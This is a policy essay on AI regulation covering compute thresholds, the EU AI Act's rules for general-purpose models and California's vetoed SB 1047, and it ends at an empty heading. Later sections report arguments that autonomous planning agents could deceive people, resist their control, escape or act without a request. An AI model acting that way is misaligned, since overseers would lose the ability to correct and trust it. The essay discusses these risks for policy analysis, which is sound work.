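IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models. The threshold had already left a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

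Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The law firm Cravath (2026) notes that this can produce powerful abilities with a fraction of the compute. Another is to have a finished model do more work on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴. Neither Biden's order nor the EU AI Act counts the compute a model uses when it runs.

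### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds defend the 10²⁶-operation threshold only as a first filter, not as proof that a model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler, like Schuett and colleagues, argue that tests of each model's abilities should then decide which safeguards its developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats thresholds for compute, ability and risk as tools that cannot replace one another.

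Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to investigate. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. Exceeding that concentration does not prove harm, but it justifies doing the full assessment.

This two-stage approach is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can test it, show that the risk is low and drop the extra precautions. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never reaches the second-stage tests. Efficiency gains make such misses more common every year.

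Heim and Koessler foresaw the problem but expected it to develop gradually. They thought improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model catch up with one trained on vastly more compute. Within months, developers began releasing reasoning models, which had been refined to work through problems at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that progress since about April 2024 had been nearly twice as fast as before.

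That evidence counts against relying on a high, fixed compute threshold, but compute can still be useful. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Ansari, who wants rules to apply when models run, still considers training compute a useful first screen.

### Updating or replacing the threshold

Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. Heim and Koessler recommended reviewing them at least every couple of months, but showed that regulators may disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs now produce stronger models. But those methods, along with cheaper chips, let more small companies build such models, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them. Research showing that models just above the threshold were safe would be a reason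 to raise it.

An automatic rule would avoid some of this argument. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This would keep the rule focused on the biggest projects without new legislation, but it would also raise the threshold while the compute needed for a given ability was falling. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year and efficiency improved sixfold, the gap between the threshold and a fixed level of ability would widen by a factor of 24 each year. Such a rule could suit a regulator who worries about the newest systems, but not one who worries about a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.

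Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower fixed threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the figure the EU already uses, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law. IT之家 reports that the company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

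A tenfold cut would help, but if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen about a hundredfold in the more than two and a half years between Biden's order and Anthropic's proposal. The financial tests spare small firms, but they would also exclude a little-known company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

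Some alternatives try to measure progress more directly. "Effective compute" adjusts the raw count for better methods, so a training run that is six times as efficient counts as six times as large. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against it because researchers had not agreed on how to calculate it and outsiders would need a developer's secrets to check the result. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. That measure reflects better methods without any adjustment. But as Kaplan explains, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would not account for much of what turns a text predictor into a capable agent.

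The remaining option is to define covered models by what they can do. Anthropic's framework suggests that governments may need to move to a capability threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act already defines frontier models this way, according to King & Spalding, and would require developers to give the government access to them for testing. A capability threshold doesn't become outdated as training becomes more efficient, but it loses the advance notice that a compute threshold provides, because developers can only guess months ahead what a model will be able to do. A regulator who wants to know about a training run before it starts will probably still need a compute threshold, and will have to keep lowering it.

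## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act also has a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but officials can add models below it. Neither provision was in the original proposal, which the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, made in April 2021. That version based the duties for each system on its purpose. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and the final law has separate duties for models and for uses.

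### The 2021 proposal and intended purpose

The Commission borrowed its approach from product-safety law, where the requirements for a product depend partly on its intended purpose (the use its maker has in mind). An AI system counted as high-risk if its purpose fell within a listed area such as immigration, critical infrastructure or education. Software that marked exams would therefore have been subject to many requirements and a spam filter to almost none, even if both used the same technique.

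*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) links this design to the AI scandals of the previous decade. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters. Both cases involved statistical tools for narrow tasks. The harm depended on the data and on how people used the results, so it makes sense to regulate such tools according to their intended purpose.

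The proposed AI Act was a poor fit for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in June 2020. GPT-3 could write a poem or summarise a medical record, and it had no particular intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick explain that the proposal was already out of date when it appeared because it kept the approach of a Commission white paper from February 2020. A firm that built a diagnostic tool on GPT-3 could have been responsible for a model it had not trained and could not inspect, while OpenAI might have had no duties.

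### The Council's text of 2022

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but had drafted most of it before the release. This version added a category of "general purpose AI" for systems with many possible uses, including those that another company might build into a high-risk product. Providers of these systems would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would work out later. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

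Some researchers thought this exception was a serious mistake. In April 2023, a group including Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak published a brief with more than 50 signatories, as Hendrix (2023) reported in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. They approved of the Council's broad definition but argued that a standard legal disclaimer should not free a developer from responsibility. They also warned against narrowing the category to chatbots. One of them, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, gave Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, as an example of a general-purpose technology that a law covering only chatbots would miss.

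The group wanted duties to begin during development, because a business that builds an app on someone else's model may know little about the model's training data or design. Mehtab Khan, another member, gave the example of a model that imitates musicians who are not paid. To address this, regulators would have to examine how the developer collected and licensed its data, which the app's maker does not control.

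Developers tended to take the opposite view, that a general model is not risky until someone uses it for a particular purpose. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. This argument is reasonable when the risk depends on the product. The same model might correct spelling in one product and rank emergency patients in another, and only the second product's maker knows enough about the patients to judge the danger. The argument is weaker for flaws that every product inherits from the model, such as bias from its training data. It is weaker still for an ability such as writing malware, which a user can misuse without anyone building a product.

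### The Parliament's text of June 2023

By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe this position as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. The draft defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

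Developers of foundation models would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test each model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and document the model, all before offering it on the market. These duties would have applied however the model was later used. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the aim was to cover the whole chain from developer to final product, so that developers would deal with problems such as language bias early.

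The Parliament also wrote extra duties for foundation models used to generate text, images, audio or video. Their developers would have had to make clear that the content came from AI, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Foundation models that generated none of these things would still have been subject to the other duties in the Parliament's text.

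### The deal of December 2023

The Commission, Council and Parliament then had to agree on one text. In the autumn, several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's approach. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for developers of foundation models. Three of the EU's largest economies now supported a position close to the developers' own. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon.

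Under the compromise, all developers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties, mostly about documentation, and developers of the most advanced models have heavier ones. The final text dropped "foundation model" as a legal term and does not define generative AI separately. It covers both under the term "general-purpose AI model". The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online, a documentation service.

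Lawmakers added most of the Act's rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT took them by surprise. But the rules are not limited to products like ChatGPT, and they can apply to models that nobody had built in 2023. Gstrein and colleagues are therefore only partly right to see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation.

### Duties for models and duties for uses

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic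 risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread through the many products built on a model. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
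- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The Act keeps the original proposal's rules on uses. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, describes further transparency duties for systems such as chatbots and image generators, including a requirement that providers mark the systems' output as artificial.

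If the hypothetical developer's model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the developer would normally have duties under both articles when the model launched in September, and its chatbot would also have to meet the transparency rules. If the hospital software firm's December product qualified as high-risk, the firm would be responsible for it under the high-risk rules. Article 53 would entitle the firm to information about the model it builds into the product, which partly addresses the researchers' complaint about businesses at the end of the chain.

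In 2026 the EU added a ban that depends even less on a system's intended purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, prohibits selling systems made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. It can therefore apply to a general image generator because of a use its developer never intended. For providers, the ban applies when they sell a system or put it into service, so it does not stop developers from building the underlying capabilities.

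### How a model enters the top tier

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical test, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

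This test is only indicative. The guidelines give the example of a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech. It meets the test but is not general-purpose, because it does only one kind of task. A weather model trained with the same compute fails the test and is also too narrow. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

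Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The provider can argue that its model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

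The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

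Designation is the Act's main way of covering dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. The interim thresholds in Biden's order had no equivalent. A practical weakness of designation is that the Commission has to find out about a model first. The duty to notify in Article 52 depends on high-impact capabilities, so a provider whose model matches the best in the world should report it even if training took only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. But the provider makes that comparison itself, and it is much easier to dispute than a compute figure.

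A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. The hypothetical developer might know in December that the training run starting in January would exceed 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could then learn of the model before it existed, as US officials would have under Biden's order.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

Lawmakers expected the 10²⁵ figure to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it and add benchmarks when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months.

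That is fast for the EU but less so for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the official text was still the original 10²⁵.

The Commission also has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models said in 2025 that they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, make it quicker for providers to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capability. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models points to a risk in raising the threshold,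 which would then miss more of the capable models that developers now train efficiently.

A higher threshold could work if the Commission quickly designated capable models below it. That would require staff who follow the newest research closely. The drafters warned that nobody at the AI Office had this job, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. Without that capacity, it is probably safer to keep the threshold low and let providers of ordinary models argue for an exemption.

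The Commission can change the thresholds, the designation criteria and the documentation requirements through delegated acts, but changing the definition of a general-purpose model would take a new law.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 give little detail on how a company should test a model or decide whether its risks are acceptable. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides more. Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, while others must find another adequate way to do so. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported, but the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond existing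 industry practice.

Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission interprets as beginning when the large first stage of training starts. During development, they run quick tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger might be a certain amount of training compute, a new stage of development or a decision to give more people access.

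The company also divides each main risk into tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, and the company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A company whose best model can help an expert attack a network might have to say when it expects to have one that can carry out the attack alone, and how it would protect that model.

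If a model's risks are not acceptable, signatories promise not to go ahead with developing, selling or using it until they have reduced those risks. The commitment covers internal use, unlike China's Interim Measures and most of the July 2023 promises to the White House. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them and allow a safety margin.

Signatories have until they place the model on the market to do the most detailed work, which is completing a full risk assessment and sending the AI Office a Model Report. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and how it has used the model so far, including to develop other models. The hypothetical developer would have to send the report by its September launch, about four months after its engineers began relying on the model. If it cancelled the launch, this deadline would not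 apply.

Officials would get some information earlier, because a signatory must finalise its general safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In this case, the AI Office could have the company's framework by February but might not see the full results for the model until September. The Act's research exemptions also make it uncertain whether the law covers a model that never reaches the market.

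### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
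| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, in areas such as education and immigration |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law |

During the first year, the AI Office could discuss compliance with providers but could not punish them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the provider withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission said beforehand that it would still try discussions first.

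The last two dates in the table were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 and 12 months. According to its preamble, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready. As a result, the rules on general-purpose models, a late addition, became enforceable more than a year before the high-risk duties that the Commission had designed the Act around.

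The delay also weakens the argument for regulating only uses. Rules on uses need competent authorities in 27 countries and standards for many kinds of product, while a single office can supervise the few companies that train the most advanced models. The Digital Omnibus extended this central supervision to many AI systems that companies build on their own models, so the AI Office now oversees most developers' own chatbots as well as the models inside them.

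### Whether the Act would cover AGI

The Act does not mention AGI, but its definition of a general-purpose model would fit most versions of AGI. A model that matched humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks would display the "significant generality" that the definition requires. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example, so a model built in a new way could also qualify.

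The 2021 proposal would have been less adaptable than the final Act. It defined AI as software that used techniques from a list and pursued "human-defined objectives". Someone could have argued that a system with a new design, or with goals that no human had given it, fell outside the law. The final text has no such list, and its definition of an AI system covers "explicit or implicit objectives".

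The Commission's 10²³ test might miss an unusual AGI, such as one trained with very little compute or one that controlled robots without producing language. But under the guidelines, a model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is general and competent at many tasks.

AGI would also very likely enter the top tier, because the first such model would match or exceed the most advanced models of its time, which is the legal standard. According to Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities, and its level of autonomy also influences them. Because the standard is relative, an AGI that later fell far behind newer models might no longer have "high impact capabilities", though it would be as dangerous as when it was released. The compute presumption or a designation could keep it in the tier.

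The Act's effect is less clear if AGI is not a single model. A developer might connect many specialised models, with memory and tools, into a system that can do what none of them could do alone. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models, and possibly none of the component models would qualify. Signatories to the Code agree to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, but this commitment applies only if at least one model is already in scope.

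Even if the Act covers AGI, its rules may not suit it. An AGI developer would have the same legal duties as the developer of a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations, and neither would need a licence before training. The Code's risk tiers would call for stronger safeguards as the model's abilities grew, but the developer would define those tiers itself.

A more immediate problem is that the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. If a company kept the first AGI in-house to work on its successor, the Act might not apply if that work counted as research.

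## California's vetoed 2024 bill and the argument over acting before harm

Unlike the EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would clearly have applied to a company that kept a large enough model in-house for research, and some of the bill's duties would have begun before training. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the months before the veto, researchers, companies and politicians argued in detail about whether a law should apply to AI systems that have not yet harmed anyone.

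### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, estimated that training the most advanced models of the time had taken about a tenth as many operations. The committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

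The bill dealt only with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included the same level of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if its actions would be a crime when done by a person. Harms of comparable gravity also counted, but not those that came from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

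| Stage | What the developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure |
| Before using the model for anything except its own training, testing or legal compliance | Assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate, and add safeguards |
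| Within 30 days of first using or releasing it | Send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance |
| Every year | Review the protocol and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |

Some of these duties would have applied during training. The protocol would have had to describe when the developer would order a full shutdown, which included stopping a training run. Developers would also have had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

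Under the bill, the hypothetical developer that starts training in January would have needed its protocol in place by then. It would have had to finish its risk assessment before its engineers began using the model in May, whereas a company that signs the EU's Code of Practice has until the September launch to complete its full report. Using the model to write training code for its successor would have counted as use, because the bill exempted only training and testing the model itself. These requirements would still have applied if the developer had cancelled the launch, but it would have had to renew its compliance statement each year only while the model remained in commercial or public use.

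The bill also banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers judged that risk themselves, without needing an official's approval, and the attorney general could sue those that broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, a first penalty could have reached $10 million, plus any damages.

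### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener later amended the bill, partly on the industry's advice, and dropped a planned enforcement division and the penalty of perjury. The Assembly passed the new version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill. OpenAI, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

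In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any such law should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

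The first two objections conflict, because the bill covered too few models if small ones can be dangerous, and too many if only high-risk settings matter. A law that applied only to high-risk settings would not cover a small, dangerous model that nobody had deployed. The complaint about basic functions also fits this bill poorly, because a developer had to assess the model for catastrophic harm, not each of its uses. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent may be able to do so even through an app meant for homework.

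Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. He vetoed the bill mostly because he rejected its criteria for which models to cover. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers some risks from internal use of models.

### The case for regulating only systems in use

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained that SB 1047 regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk applications. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make this argument more fully in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A single general-purpose model can discriminate when screening job applicants, produce unsuitable content when writing children's stories, breach a client's confidentiality when drafting legal documents, and introduce security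 flaws when helping with code. These uses share little except the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute, so a rule for the whole model has to rely on those features. They are easy to measure but are often poor guides to harm.

Testing general-purpose models raises a similar problem. An evaluator can check a program that predicts loan defaults against what borrowers actually did. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. The results may not predict how the model performs in real work. Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047 by name because a developer who tests a model in isolation can't account for the people and organisations that will use it.

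This argument is convincing for hiring or legal work, but less so for a cyberattack on a power grid, because rules on use mainly restrain people who obey them. A bank will check its lending software if the law requires it, but a criminal group will ignore the requirement. Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties under three conditions: rules on use would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They compare catastrophic harm from AI to nuclear accidents, which regulators try to prevent with detailed technical rules because the damage is irreversible. The harms SB 1047 addressed were severe enough to meet this test, but in 2024 people disagreed mainly about whether they were plausible and whether the bill's benefits outweighed its costs.

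Wang and colleagues also suggest controlling other steps toward a disaster. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs biological knowledge, materials, a laboratory and time to grow and test the pathogen. Governments can screen orders for biological materials and license researchers who handle dangerous agents, and these measures work whichever model the attacker uses. But AI could weaken some of them, for example by finding a recipe that needs no controlled ingredients, and a cyberattack has far fewer physical steps to control.

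#### Speculative risks and mistaken rules

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the evidence for such laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could settle the matter. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in this sense. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does immense damage by pursuing something its makers did not intend, as a speculative risk.

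They expect the ordinary process of adopting technology to catch most misaligned systems. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it ever made important decisions. They also think that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no comparable past events, as there are for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 felt that the government was overstepping its authority in this way.

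An early version of the bill also shows how a rule for unknown systems can go wrong. It exempted developers from most of their duties if they could show, before training, that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it had them. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it.

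Supporters of early rules can reply that uncertainty is a reason to gather information, which much of SB 1047 was designed to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection however AI develops, and the bill included all three. Their objection applies much more strongly to the bill's ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because a developer or a court would have to predict a kind of harm that had never happened.

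#### The cost to research and open models

The Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have harshly penalized developers for failing to foresee how other people might misuse their models. It expected this to discourage research and hurt startups. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, thought the bill would lead to fewer new models and entrench the largest companies.

The $100 million threshold addresses most of the concern about startups and universities. The committee also noted that the required risk assessments were broadly similar to those large developers already claimed to do. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so the bill did not require a kill switch in open models that others had downloaded.

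That does not fully answer the concern about open models. A developer that publishes its weights cannot control what others do with them, and changing a model's behaviour takes very little computing. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning (further training on new data) begins to have an effect after 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. The final bill still required developers to test for the risks of later changes, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A company that sold access through its own servers could monitor such changes, but one that published weights would have had to anticipate them. The burden would have fallen on a few large companies, but many smaller firms and researchers depend on the weights those companies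 publish.

#### Present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as entrenched bias, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power deserve more attention than catastrophes. Some critics of SB 1047 went further and called the fear of extinction a distraction from discriminatory software.

California's record is evidence that a legislature can address both the current harms of AI and possible future ones. In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws on the current harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

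A better version of the argument is that a measure against one danger can make another worse. Limiting who may build or publish powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also give a few companies more power. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people using AI for their own ends, so they generally want powerful AI to be more widely available. No one can fully satisfy both concerns. SB 1047 avoided the worst of this conflict because it did not limit who could train a model, though its ban on dangerous releases could still have kept some weights private.

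### The case for reaching further

On 5 February 2024, two days before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Bengio argued for earlier rules at the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. The committee was studying a bill that included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. According to the committee's official transcript, *Evidence* (2024), Bengio supported the act but thought it neglected risks that arise early in a system's life. He wanted developers of the most capable systems to register them with the government and show that they were safe before training was complete. Regulators could use this information to set requirements for later permits.

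Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, asked whether it went too far to cover general-purpose AI. A company in his district was training a specialised system to tell scallops from surf clams. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems most needed covering, because they could be the most dangerous if misused and their harms were the most uncertain. He added that stricter oversight would encourage developers to build specialised systems when those were good enough, as they were for most uses in business, science and medicine.

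#### Harm before release

A thief can steal a model's weights before its release, and a system that can act on its own might cause damage during a test. In a 2024 *Science* article, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that companies were turning to general systems that could act and pursue goals autonomously. The risks they listed included an irreversible loss of human control.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed a much stricter rule than SB 1047. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which plan far ahead to achieve a goal. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control if that helps it succeed. They argued that tests probably won't reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore wanted to ban developers from building such agents and to strictly control the resources needed to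 build them.

Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on throughout development and use. They argue that defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internals, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues have less confidence in testing. If they are right, SB 1047 was too weak, because its main safeguard was a risk assessment by the developer. But their own rule would be hard to apply, because a regulator would have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" without relying on the tests they distrust. This is presumably why they also wanted to control resources, which officials can measure.

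#### Slow laws and fast development

The Assembly committee quoted the Washington think tank CNAS, which argued that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. CNAS reasoned that AI advances faster than policymakers can act, nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and other developers soon acquire the same abilities. Bengio noted that Canada's approach would take about two years to become enforceable even after its bill passed. He thought an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than no law.

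Perkins reasonably replied that slow legislatures are also slow to correct their mistakes. Canada's parliament might not return to a subject for five to ten years. He also didn't want to solve this by letting officials fill in the details, which he compared to a blank cheque. The imperfect bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had parliament prorogued, and Canada had no better law in its place.

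#### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot get them back. A flaw in a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers is easier to fix, because the company can change or withdraw the service. This is a strong reason to check an open model before its release. It supports regulating training or internal use only because weights could be stolen at those stages, and stolen weights are just as hard to recall.

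In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that limits on release achieve much. Open models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, AI has no physical bottleneck that would keep others from catching up. A government trying to stop a dangerous ability from spreading would need more and more restrictions, and one breakthrough in cheaper training could still defeat them. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix flaws in their software.

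They point out that programs for finding security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. These programs were available to anyone but mostly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. But the two authors admit that earlier attacks caused serious damage before defences caught up, and that tests before release could give defenders more time. A few months may be enough to patch important software, if someone uses the time to do it.

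#### Who can prevent the harm

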